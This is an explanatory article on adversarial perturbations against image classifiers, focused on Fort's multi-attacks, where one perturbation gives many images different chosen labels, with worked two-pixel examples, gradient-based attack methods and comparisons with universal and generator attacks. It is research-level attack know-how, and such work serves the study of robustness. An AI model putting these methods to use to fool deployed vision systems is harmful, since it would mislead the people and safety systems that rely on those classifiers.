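# Multi-target adversarial perturbations and the geometry of high-confidence decision regions

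## Classifiers, decision regions and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from a large set of pictures that people have labelled. An adversarial perturbation is a change to a picture meant to make the classifier err, usually too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they found such a change for every picture they tried on every network they studied. In one set of examples, the changes made a network label a group of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

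A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label, and an adversarial perturbation moves an image from one region into another. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) found single perturbations that can be added to a hundred or more images to make the classifier give each image a label chosen for that image. This raises the question of what shape the regions must have for such perturbations to exist.

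### An image as a point

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, with three for each pixel giving the amounts of red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, holds 60,000 pictures in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a file layout in which each picture is a row of 3,072 bytes, with all the red values first, then the green, then the blue. If each number is a coordinate, the picture is a point in a space with 3,072 axes, called the input space. Researchers usually divide the values by 255 so that each runs from 0 to 1, which makes the set of all possible pictures a cube with sides of length 1.

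ImageNet is a much larger collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a subset with 1,000 classes and over a million labelled photographs. Networks commonly take these photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, so the input space has 150,528 dimensions.

A perturbation is a list of numbers the same length as the picture's list of pixel values, with negative numbers allowed. Adding it to a picture moves the point that represents the picture. Adding it to two different pictures moves both points by the same distance in the same direction, though they may pass through different decision regions.

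### Logits, confidence and regions

The last layer of the network produces one number per class, the logit, and the label is the class with the largest logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_C)]

where C is the number of classes. People read these numbers as probabilities, and the largest of them is the network's confidence. Only the differences between logits count, since adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were.

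The decision region of a class is the set of inputs to which the classifier gives that label. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, where the logits of their classes are tied for the largest. Every input has a largest logit, so the regions fill the whole input cube, including the vast majority of images, which look like television static. An image can be very close to a boundary even when the region containing it is large. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) makes this distinction between local and overall geometry.

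A high-confidence region contains only the inputs to which the classifier gives a class a probability above some threshold. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) set the threshold at 0.9 and measure how many directions these regions extend in. By their figures, standard CIFAR-10 networks often have a confidence of 95% or more on test images they classify correctly, while networks trained to resist attacks have 60% to 70%, so many images that a resistant network labels correctly lie outside its high-confidence regions.

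### What confidence measures

Softmax outputs obey the axioms of probability, but they need not match how often the classifier is right, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out using CIFAR-10 as its example. A classifier is calibrated if they do match, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that an old five-layer network was close to calibrated, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. By contrast, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that the newer ImageNet models they tested were underconfident on ordinary images.

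Even perfect calibration would describe only averages over ordinary pictures, so it would be little guide to a point that an attacker has chosen or one that resembles no photograph. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presents images that people cannot recognise as anything but that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a related result for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor drives the confidence in some class towards 1. As the paper notes, the theorem does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values are bounded. It is still a good reason not to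 treat high confidence as a sign that an input looks like the training data.

### A classifier small enough to draw

Most of the geometry already appears in a made-up classifier for pictures of two grey pixels, with values x and y between 0 and 1. Let it have three classes and these logits:

- cat: 2x − 2y + 3
- dog: 5x + 2y − 1.5
- ship: −6x + 4y + 2.5

For the mid-grey picture (0.5, 0.5), the logits are 3, 2 and 1.5. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the label is "cat".

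To draw the regions, set the logits equal in pairs. Cat ties with dog on the line 3x + 4y = 4.5, cat with ship on 6y − 8x = 0.5, and dog with ship on 11x − 2y = 4. All three lines pass through (0.5, 0.75). From that point one boundary slopes down to the right-hand edge of the square at (1, 0.375), another slopes down to the left-hand edge at (0, 0.083), and the last climbs almost straight to the top. Cat has the bottom of the square, ship the upper left and dog the upper right. Each region is convex, with straight sides. The same is true in 3,072 dimensions: Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, show that the regions of any linear classifier are convex polyhedra, and they give the formula for the distance to each boundary. Write w for the list of pixel weights in a logit. Then

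distance to the tie with class k = (z_cat − z_k) / length of (w_k − w_cat)

For dog, the gap between the logits is 1 and the weights differ by (3, 4), which has Euclidean length 5, so the distance is 0.2. For ship, the gap is 1.5 and the weights differ by (−8, 6), which has length 10, so the distance is 0.15. Ship's region is the nearest even though ship is the least probable label at this point, because moving towards ship closes its gap twice as fast as moving towards dog closes dog's.

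The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary meets it at a right angle, so it points along the difference in weights. It is (0.12, 0.16) for dog and (−0.12, 0.09) for ship. Each ends exactly on the boundary, where the two classes tie, so a working attack has to go slightly further. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen theirs by 2%. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) uses the right angle to check attacks against deep networks, since a perturbation that meets the boundary at any other angle cannot be the shortest.

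When an attacker wants one particular class, the formula for a single boundary gives only a lower limit on the distance to that class, because a third region can make the true distance longer. For example, the picture (0.9, 0.5) is a dog, and the nearest point where dog and ship tie is 0.44 away, at about (0.47, 0.58). But cat scores higher than both there, and the nearest point of the ship region is the corner at (0.5, 0.75), which is 0.47 away.

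Crossing a boundary also takes a smaller perturbation than reaching high confidence. On the boundary between cat and ship, 0.15 from the mid-grey picture, each of the two classes has a probability of only 0.42. The probability of ship doesn't pass 0.9 until the total distance in the same direction reaches 0.40. These confidences depend partly on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 3 raises the confidence in "cat" at the starting point from 0.63 to 0.94 without moving any boundary or changing any label.

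### Finding a perturbation in a real network

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. Starting from the mid-grey picture, an untargeted attack needs a push of 0.15, which changes the label to ship, and an attack targeting dog needs 0.2. An untargeted attack never needs a larger push than a targeted one from the same picture, because it can use whichever wrong class is nearest.

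Szegedy and colleagues stated the targeted problem as a minimisation: find the smallest r such that the classifier gives x + r the label l, while x + r stays inside the cube. A deep network's boundaries are curved, so no simple formula solves this. What attackers can do is follow the slope. They choose a loss that is small when the target's probability is high, normally the cross-entropy −ln p(target), and compute how the loss changes with each pixel value. The computation is backpropagation, the same one that trains the network. In training, the pictures stay fixed and the weights move. In an attack, the weights stay fixed and the perturbation P moves, a little at a time, against the gradient:

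P ← P − η × (gradient of the loss with respect to P)

where η sets the size of the step. In the two-pixel example, with ship as the target and η = 0.01, the first step is (−0.076, 0.042) and the second is (−0.063, 0.036). They bring the picture to (0.36, 0.58), just inside the ship region. The whole push has length 0.159, against a minimum of 0.15. For an untargeted attack one climbs the loss of the correct label.

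Several well-known attacks are variants of this. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount ε in a single step. On preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 0.1, it caused one network to misclassify 87.15% of images, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps and brings the perturbation back within the permitted size after each one. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, uses the previous section's calculation to choose a step, takes it, and repeats until the label changes.

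None of these methods is certain to find the smallest perturbation, or any perturbation where one exists, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. For example, defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote better attacks that succeeded against it on 100% of images.

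### The size of a perturbation

Two common measures of a perturbation's size are the L2 norm and the L∞ norm. The L2 norm is the perturbation's straight-line length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. In the two-pixel example, the smallest push towards ship is (−0.12, 0.09) by L2 but (−0.107, 0.107) by L∞, which spreads the change evenly. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such norm perfectly measures how similar images look to people.

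The L2 length of a perturbation means little without the number of dimensions, D. If each of the D pixel values changes by ε, up or down, the L2 length is ε√D. CIFAR-10 experiments commonly limit ε to 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Changing every value by that much gives an L2 length of about 1.7 at 3,072 dimensions and about 12.2 at 150,528. The larger figure does not mean a more visible change. Salvatore and colleagues put the typical distance between two random points of the cube at about √(D/6), which is 23 for the small pictures and 158 for the large ones, so the perturbation is close to 8% of the typical distance in both cases.

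The conversion gives only the extreme case, because a perturbation can also be concentrated in a few values. An L2 limit of 0.5, also common for CIFAR-10, allows a change of about 2.3/255 per value if the attacker changes every value equally, which is well within the L∞ limit of 8/255. But it also allows the attacker to change a single value by half its full range, which the L∞ limit forbids. Each limit therefore allows some perturbations that the other forbids.

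The effect of many tiny input changes on a logit also depends on the input dimension, D. Goodfellow and colleagues show that if the weights of a linear logit have average size m, changing every input by ε can shift the logit by εmD. With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the shift is about 1 at 3,072 dimensions and 47 at 150,528. This comparison assumes that the weights stay the same size as the input grows, which need not hold in a trained network.

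### Robust accuracy

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within a fixed limit, measured in a given norm. Computing this exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors.

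On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, Salvatore and colleagues report an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unperturbed images and 0% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy in 2017 with adversarial training, which means training on perturbed examples with their correct labels. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% accuracy on unperturbed images and 75.28% under attack. So for at least 18 of every 100 test images, this model labels the image correctly but mislabels some point within 8/255 of it.

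## One perturbation that gives many images different chosen labels

An ordinary targeted attack computes a new perturbation for every picture. In a multi-attack, a single perturbation has to serve all of them. The attacker takes n pictures, X_1 to X_n, chooses a target label for each, c_1 to c_n, and looks for a perturbation P such that

label of (X_i + P) = c_i, for every i from 1 to n

In Fort's example, one P makes a network label a cat as a tree, a tortoise as a plane and a house as a dinosaur. The target labels can repeat, and they need not be related to the pictures. The label pattern is the list of labels the network gives the n pictures with P added. A multi-attack succeeds when this pattern matches the one the attacker chose.

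This definition doesn't limit the size of P or require high confidence. Each image's target class only needs to have the largest logit, and with 1,000 classes that could in principle happen at a probability barely above 0.001.

### A multi-attack on two pixels

The classifier for two-pixel pictures from the previous section can illustrate a multi-attack. Suppose picture A, at (0.5, 0.5), is a cat and picture B, at (0.9, 0.5), is a dog, and the attacker wants A to be classified as a ship and B as a cat. Adding (−0.19, 0.04) to both pictures moves A to (0.31, 0.54), inside the ship region, and B to (0.71, 0.54), inside the cat region.

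A alone needs a push of at least 0.15 to reach the ship region, and B alone needs one of at least 0.04 to reach the cat region. The shortest push that does both has length 0.155, only 0.005 more than A needs alone. The increase is this small because the two boundaries in this example happen to be at right angles, so pushing straight across one doesn't change the distance to the other.

Some label patterns are impossible. For example, no perturbation of any size gets A labeled as a dog and B as a ship. The same perturbation moves both pictures equally, so B stays 0.4 to the right of A, but on any horizontal line the ship region is to the left of the dog region. Whether a multi-attack exists therefore depends on how the regions are arranged, so a successful one on a real network is evidence about that arrangement.

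### Computing the perturbation

Fort uses the gradient method from the previous section and changes only the loss, which is now an average over the n pairs of picture and target:

L(P) = (1/n) × [CE_1 + CE_2 + … + CE_n]

where CE_i is the cross-entropy for the input X_i + P and the target c_i. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. So at each step the program works out, for every picture, the change that would most quickly raise the probability of that picture's target, and moves P by the mean of these changes.

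In the two-pixel example with a step size of 0.01, picture A alone would move P by (−0.076, 0.042) and picture B alone would move it by (−0.016, −0.022). P moves by the mean, (−0.046, 0.010). Both moves go left, so their horizontal parts reinforce each other, while their vertical parts mostly cancel. The classifier labels B a cat after three such steps and A a ship after five. P is then the perturbation given above.

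On a real network, the program adds the same P to a batch of pictures, runs the network on all of them and backpropagates the average loss to P. Fort updates P with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step separately for each pixel value. The learning rate is 0.01, which Fort picked arbitrarily. An attacker working on a single picture would use the same tools. All the experiments ran within hours on one graphics processor.

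The update, as Fort writes it, doesn't shrink P to fit a size limit as projected gradient descent does, so Fort measures how large P turns out to be.

A low average loss also doesn't guarantee many successes. Suppose one picture's target already has the largest logit, with a probability of 0.4. Raising that probability to 0.99 lowers the picture's loss by 0.91 but changes no label. Raising the probability of another picture's target from 0.0001 to 0.0002 lowers the loss by only 0.69, though that picture doesn't yet have its target label. The gradient from a picture shrinks towards zero as its target's probability approaches 1, but until then the optimiser can keep reducing the loss on pictures that already have the right label. Fort names this as one of two weaknesses of the method. The other is that in a large batch the optimiser can settle on the easiest pictures.

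### How many pictures one perturbation can serve

Most of Fort's experiments attack ResNet50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The images come from CIFAR-10 rather than ImageNet, and Fort enlarges them from 32 × 32 to as much as 224 × 224 pixels.

To test how many images one perturbation could relabel, Fort varied the batch size at a resolution of 224 × 224 and stopped the optimiser after 200 steps. Every image received its target label in batches of up to about 160. In larger batches, the number of successes kept rising, but some images did not get their target labels.

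The figure of 160 is the most reliable, because those batches fully meet the definition. Larger batches are easier than they look, since the optimiser can in effect select which pictures miss their targets, and Fort thinks this probably happened. A plain optimiser reached 160 in 200 steps, and a longer run or a loss that ignored pictures already at their targets might exceed it. From such counts Fort estimates that an image is surrounded by about 10^O(100) high-confidence regions, where the exponent is of the order of 100.

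### Resolution

A second experiment varied the resolution while keeping the same 1,024 pictures and the same target for each, which Fort had drawn at random from the 1,000 classes. Fort resized each picture to r × r, added a perturbation of the same resolution, and rescaled the sum to the 224 × 224 that the network takes. The network and its regions therefore stayed the same, while the number of values the attacker controls rose from 3,072 at r = 32 to 150,528 at r = 224. Because rescaling is linear, an attacker working at a low resolution is confined to a flat subspace of coarse patterns within the full input space.

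The more values the attacker controlled, the more of the 1,024 pictures reached their targets. The count seemed to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the resolution r, though Fort judged this "by visual inspection alone". If the relation holds, each doubling of the resolution adds the same number of pictures to the count but quadruples the number of values the attacker controls, so many of the extra values would be of little use.

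This is weak evidence for a logarithmic law, and it is safer to conclude only that higher resolution helps. The evidence comes from the partial successes of one large batch, where the optimiser could favour easy images, and a slowly rising power of r might look much the same on a graph.

The perturbations ended with roughly the same L2 length at every resolution, but the largest change to any one value was smaller at higher resolutions. This would be expected if the same length is spread over more values. From r = 32 to r = 224, the number of values grows 49-fold, so at equal L2 length the root-mean-square change per value falls to one seventh.

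Even at the highest resolution, the perturbation's L∞ norm was well above the 8/255 that robustness tests commonly allow, so it wasn't small by that standard, though Fort's summary of the work describes it as small. The experiments show that a single perturbation can move all the pictures to points with their chosen labels. Because the optimisation didn't limit the perturbation's size, they leave open how many pictures could be given their chosen labels by a perturbation within 8/255.

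### Noise in place of pictures

Fort repeated the attack on 1,024 images of random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the real pictures, again at 224 × 224 with 200 steps. In two runs of each kind, the number of successes rose similarly for noise and pictures, and the perturbations grew to similar sizes. With enough added noise, copies of one picture could be used in place of different pictures.

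So the attack does not seem to depend on what the pictures show. Enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures are blurry and unlike the photographs ResNet50 was trained on, and the main result would mean less if the network were vulnerable only near such unusual inputs. The result with noise only partly addresses this worry, because noise is also unlike the training photographs. Fort does not report a comparison with sharp ImageNet photographs, which would be a better test because the network is usually confident and correct on them.

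### Ensembles and random labels

Two further experiments change the network instead of the pictures. Both run for 500 steps on batches of 128 pictures at 32 × 32 pixels, using ten-class networks that Fort trained on CIFAR-10. Chance matters more with ten classes. If the targets are spread evenly over the classes, a perturbation that merely scrambled the labels would produce the target label for about 13 of the 128 pictures, whereas with 1,000 classes it would usually produce none.

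For the first of these experiments, Fort trained ten small networks, each with four convolutional layers and a final linear layer, from different random starting weights. Fort then combined some or all of them into an ensemble, a classifier whose logits are the averages of its members' logits, and ran the attack three times at each ensemble size. The attack gave fewer images their target labels as the ensemble grew.

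One explanation is that averaging removes some of the irregular regions specific to a single network, leaving fewer label patterns within reach. But the number of steps was fixed, so the result is equally compatible with the patterns still being there and the optimiser needing more steps to find them. Fort also tested only small networks here.

The second experiment compares two ResNet50 networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 with its real labels and one trained on the same pictures with labels that Fort shuffled at random and then kept fixed. A picture of a frog might therefore be labelled "truck" every time the network saw it. A large enough network can memorise such labels perfectly, even though they are unrelated to what the pictures show. The network trained on shuffled labels was easier to attack. A perturbation of a given size moved more pictures to their targets, and more pictures reached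 their targets in total.

A likely reason is that memorising forces boundaries into places where real labels would not require them. Two similar frog images with different labels need a boundary between them, so the regions have to be more finely interleaved, and more label patterns should be available nearby. Fort did not measure the regions directly, so this remains an interpretation. The experiment does show that the ease of a multi-attack depends on what the network has learned, since both copies have the same design and number of input pixels.

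### New pictures and later work

Fort counts successes only on the pictures that the optimiser used. It's not obvious what success on a new picture would mean, because Fort assigns targets at random and a new picture has none. Success on a new picture can be defined if the attacker assigns targets by category. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *Semantic Router* with models that take both images and text, and they describe Fort's perturbation as one that works only on its training set.

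Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Fort's experiments, though it would not be hard, since the code is public and the computing needs are modest. So far, the evidence for multi-attacks on a hundred or more images comes from one paper, and mostly from one network.

Fort also applies the same loss to sets of inputs derived from one image, such as points spaced along a line or on a grid in a plane. This way, Fort chooses the labels along the line or arranges the labels in the plane to form a picture.

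### Attacks with similar names

Several other attacks, with names such as "universal", "multi-target" or "multi-label", differ from a multi-attack in how many perturbations they produce and which images those perturbations have to work on.

| Attack | What it produces | Labels it aims for | Pictures it must work on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-attack | One perturbation | A chosen label for each picture | The n pictures used to make it |
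| Universal perturbation | One perturbation | Any wrong label, or one target for all | Most pictures, including new ones |
| Generator with a choice of target | A new perturbation for each picture and target | Whichever target the attacker enters | New pictures |
| Universal attack on a multi-label classifier | One perturbation for each set of labels | A change to every label in the set | New pictures that contain those labels |

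Universal perturbations are the most closely related attacks. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025), in *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, trace them to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who built the first, an untargeted one, by running DeepFool on many images and accumulating the results. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines the targeted version as a perturbation, no larger than a stated limit, that gives a sufficiently large set of images the same target label.

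If all the targets in Fort's loss are the same, it becomes a loss for a targeted universal perturbation, though the size limit and the test on new pictures still differ. A targeted universal perturbation needs one region to lie in the same direction from most pictures, while a multi-attack needs different regions to lie in the same direction from different pictures. A universal perturbation might also work by being so strong that the picture underneath hardly affects the output, but a multi-attack can't work that way because all n pictures would then get the same label.

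**Generators** are networks that an attacker trains to produce perturbations. Early ones could target only one class each, so covering all of ImageNet's classes required training a thousand of them. Han, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Once a MAN*, trained a single generator that takes a picture and a target label and returns an altered picture. One part of its training loss rewards the target label, and the other keeps the altered picture close to the original. By their count, covering every ImageNet class took 280,000 training iterations instead of 120 million.

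Han and colleagues call this a multi-target attack, which is easy to confuse with Fort's multi-attack. Their generator makes a separate perturbation for each pair of picture and target, while a multi-attack on 160 pictures uses the same perturbation for all of them. They tested the generator on 5,000 ImageNet validation pictures with ten random targets each, and more than 98% of the 50,000 resulting perturbations succeeded against the network it had trained on.

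*Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder case, attacking networks that its generator never had access to. It uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to shift the picture slightly. A fine-tuned copy of the model then moves the shifted picture back towards an ordinary-looking image that the classifier will assign to the target class, and a final step limits every pixel change to at most 16/255. Averaged over six other networks and eight target classes, a version trained against the network Inception-v3 succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 53% for the best earlier multi-target generator.

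The paper calls the attack "instance-agnostic", a term it also applies to universal perturbations. Here the term means only that the attacker doesn't run a new optimisation for each picture. The perturbation still depends on both the picture and the target.

The generator in *Once a MAN* can target only classes it was trained on. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, remove that restriction by giving the generator an example picture of the target class instead of a label. It learns to make the network's internal response to the altered picture resemble its response to the example. They trained it on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. On VGG19, the network used in training, it produced the unseen target class 63% of the time. An older generator that takes labels succeeded 0.08% of the time, which is no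 better than chance.

All three generators are tested on pictures not used in their training, and all three work within a stated size limit, so on both counts the evidence is stronger than Fort's. However, it is evidence that modest perturbations can move an ordinary picture into many different target regions, one at a time. It does not bear on whether a single perturbation can move many pictures into different regions at once.

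**Multi-label classifiers** can assign several labels to one picture, such as "road", "person" and "vehicle", by making a separate yes-or-no decision for each. With C possible labels there are 2^C possible combinations. For 25 labels, that is more than 33 million combinations, of which 53,130 have exactly five labels. Mahmood and Elhamifar want to find, for any set of labels, a universal perturbation that flips every label in the set, in any picture that contains them, without changing the other labels. They use "target" to mean a label to be changed, whereas Fort uses it to mean the label to be produced. "Multi" refers to many labels on one picture in their work, and to many pictures with one label each in Fort's.

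Computing a separate perturbation for every combination of labels would take far too long, so Mahmood and Elhamifar compute one for each label and add up the ones they need. Plain addition works poorly if the perturbations were computed independently. In tests on 100 labels from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, such perturbations succeeded 97.6% of the time on one label, but the sum of two succeeded only 29.6% of the time and the sum of ten never did. Finding the best weights for the sum raised the rate for two labels to 49.4% but left the rate for ten at zero.

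Mahmood and Elhamifar fixed this by training each perturbation while adding random combinations of the others to it. The sums then succeeded 95.2% of the time even on sets of 20 labels, and flipped only 1.7% of the labels outside the set. They also looked at the planes that pairs of perturbations span, and found no prominent area where both labels flip when the perturbations were made separately.

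Making a separate perturbation for each picture and adding them up to build a multi-attack would probably run into the same problem. Each perturbation would work for its own picture only until adding the others moved that picture somewhere else. Fort's method avoids this by computing every picture's gradient at X_i + P, with the whole shared perturbation already added.

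## Why the same perturbation affects different images differently

A perturbation adds the same numbers to every picture, so any difference in its effect must come from where the pictures start and how the network responds there. In a linear classifier only the starting point matters, because the weights are the same for every picture and adding P changes a given logit by the same amount in every case. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) points out that such a change can push a linear model towards one class or another but can't alter how it processes the input. This constant shift is why some label patterns were impossible in the two-pixel example.

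Deep networks are nonlinear, so their gradients differ from image to image, and a single perturbation P can affect each image differently. P may carry each image across a different decision boundary, or it may move all the images into a distant region of the network's internal space, where the differences between them determine which label each one gets.

### A flat boundary near each picture

The half-space model is a simplified picture of the first account. It serves here as an illustration and is not a published result. Suppose each picture X_i has one flat boundary near it, with its present class on one side and its target class on the other. Let t_i be the distance to that boundary and u_i the direction straight towards it, written as a vector of length 1. This is the direction of the gradient of the target's logit minus the present class's logit. The picture changes label when

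u_i · P > t_i

The left-hand side is the component of P along u_i, which is how far P moves the picture towards its boundary. Movement at right angles to u_i doesn't change that distance, so P can include movement in those directions to affect the other pictures.

Suppose the n directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. Then for any numbers b_1 to b_n, there is a perturbation P with u_i · P = b_i for every i. An attacker can set b_i just above t_i for the pictures that should change and to 0 for those that should not, so n flat boundaries allow all 2^n label patterns, or about 10^30 patterns for 100 pictures.

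Linear independence guarantees that a perturbation exists, but it doesn't keep the perturbation small. For two pictures that are both at distance t from their boundaries, the shortest perturbation that moves both across has length

t / cos(θ/2)

where θ is the angle between the two directions. If the directions coincide, the length is t, and the second picture costs nothing extra. At a right angle it is 1.41t, at 120 degrees 2t, and at 170 degrees 11.5t. If the directions are exactly opposite, they are no longer independent and no perturbation works.

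At right angles the pushes don't interfere, so the attacker can add up the separate perturbations. The length of the sum follows from Pythagoras:

length of P = √(t_1² + t_2² + … + t_n²)

In the two-pixel example, the distances were 0.15 and 0.04, which gives a perturbation length of 0.155, as before. When all the distances equal t, the length is t√n. No shorter perturbation works, because P must have a component of at least t along each of n perpendicular directions.

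One hundred pictures therefore need a perturbation only ten times as long as one picture does. If a single picture needs an L2 length of 0.5, a hundred need 5. A perturbation of length 5 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture changes each value by about 3.3/255, compared with 23/255 for the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 picture. In this model, a multi-attack on a hundred large pictures could fit within the usual limit of 8/255. Fort's perturbations were larger, but the optimiser did not minimise their size.

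The half-space model fails when a picture moves far enough to reach a decision boundary that the model omits. In the two-pixel classifier, no single perturbation makes picture A classify as a dog and picture B as a ship. The half-space model wrongly allows one because the two directions involved are linearly independent. Its shortest solution, about (−0.35, 0.51), moves A to a point where the dog and cat logits are equal, but the ship logit there is 4.4 higher than both.

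With 1,000 classes, each picture's target class must score higher than 999 others, so each picture contributes 999 inequalities instead of one. For 160 pictures that makes 159,840 inequalities, more than the number of dimensions, so their directions can't all be linearly independent. Linear independence therefore no longer guarantees a solution, but one can still exist, and Fort found one for 160 pictures.

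### Are real gradients close to perpendicular?

Randomly chosen directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In D dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 1/√D, which is 0.018 for D = 3,072 and 0.0026 for D = 150,528. But a network's gradients are not random, because every image passes through the same weights, and images that look alike may well have similar gradients.

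Some of the evidence comes from adversarial reprogramming, a related technique that predates Fort's multi-attack paper by five years. Elsayed and colleagues placed small pictures in the middle of a large patterned frame and optimised the frame so that an ImageNet network's labels stood for the classes of a new task, with "tench" standing for the digit 0, for example, and "goldfish" for 1. Six networks correctly classified 95% to 98% of new handwritten digits and 59% to 69% of new CIFAR-10 pictures. A single frame could thus make a network assign ten arbitrary labels to ten categories of picture.

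Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, explain this with a linear approximation. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, a perturbation can reduce the average loss by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the average gradient's entries. When the images' gradients point in conflicting directions, they partly cancel in the average, so little reduction is possible. They measure the cancellation by dividing the size of the average gradient by the average size of the individual gradients. They call this ratio gradient alignment, and it equals 1 when nothing cancels.

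They write that perpendicular gradients are enough to make the ratio 1, but that is true only if the gradients involve different pixels, as in their example. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their second entries cancel, so the ratio is one half. For n random gradients that each involve every pixel, the ratio is about 1/√n. This restates the half-space result for a perturbation of fixed length, which moves each picture only 1/√n as far when it is shared among n perpendicular directions.

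Across 14 reprogramming tasks, Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with gradient alignment at the end of the optimisation, but no significant correlation with alignment at the start. In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) call the correlation with final alignment unsurprising and doubt that it helps to predict success. Their doubt is reasonable, because an attacker can measure the final alignment only after finding the perturbation.

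The published model closest to the half-space model is in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017). It also gives each picture one flat boundary, but the perturbation may produce any wrong label and may work as either P or −P. The paper proves that if the directions to the boundaries lie close to an m-dimensional subspace, a perturbation whose length grows like √m will fool the classifier on most pictures.

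For deep networks, though, m is too large for this to explain why universal perturbations can be so small. The missing part of the explanation is the curvature of the decision boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found directions, shared by many images, in which the boundaries bend so that a smaller perturbation crosses them. Random perturbations drawn from these directions fooled a small CIFAR-10 network on nearly 85% of new images, while perturbations of the same length drawn from the directions straight towards the boundaries fooled it less often. If multi-attacks can use curvature in the same way, t√n overstates the length they need.

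### A shared shift and a smaller deflection

The second account starts from the opposite end, with the perturbation as the main input and the picture as a modification of it. Li and colleagues developed it for multimodal models, which take a picture and a text prompt and answer in text. Such a model contains a vision encoder, a network that turns the picture into a list of internal numbers called features. If φ is the encoder and P the perturbation, their approximation for a picture x is

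φ(x + P) ≈ φ(P) + J x

J is the Jacobian at the point P, a table of how fast each feature changes with each pixel value. The first term is the same for every picture. Li and colleagues call it the dominant shift because it moves every picture's features away from where they normally lie. The second term, the semantic deflection, depends on the picture. If the shift ends where regions for different outputs lie close together, a modest deflection is enough to determine which region the features land in.

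Englert and Lazić prove that something similar can happen in a network simple enough to analyse completely, with one layer of hidden ReLU units and random weights. The network chooses between two classes by the sign of its output. Adding P to the input adds a constant to each hidden unit's input, and that constant is the same for every image. If there are no more units than input dimensions, the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, so the attacker can choose each unit's constant separately, by the same algebra as in the half-space model. They choose 0 for units that help the attack and a negative constant for units that hinder it.

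The negative constants tend to turn off the hindering units, so the label then depends on the picture's effect on the other units. If the network's width and the task's difficulty meet certain conditions, the expected accuracy on the new task can come arbitrarily close to 100% as the input dimension grows. Englert and Lazić also prove that training can remove this effect. After a network is trained to convergence on one kind of cleanly separated data, no perturbation gives better than chance accuracy on certain new tasks as they become harder.

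Li and colleagues also derive a limit on what a shared perturbation can do. As in the two-pixel example, adding P to two pictures leaves the difference between them unchanged. Let L be the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch the distance between any two inputs. Then

distance between the two pictures' features ≤ L × distance between the two pictures

If the feature map had a Lipschitz constant L of 50 and two frames from a dashboard camera were 2 apart, adding the same perturbation to both could put their features at most 100 apart. If the two target outputs needed features further apart than that, the attack would be impossible. Identical images are 0 apart, so the same perturbation always gives them the same output.

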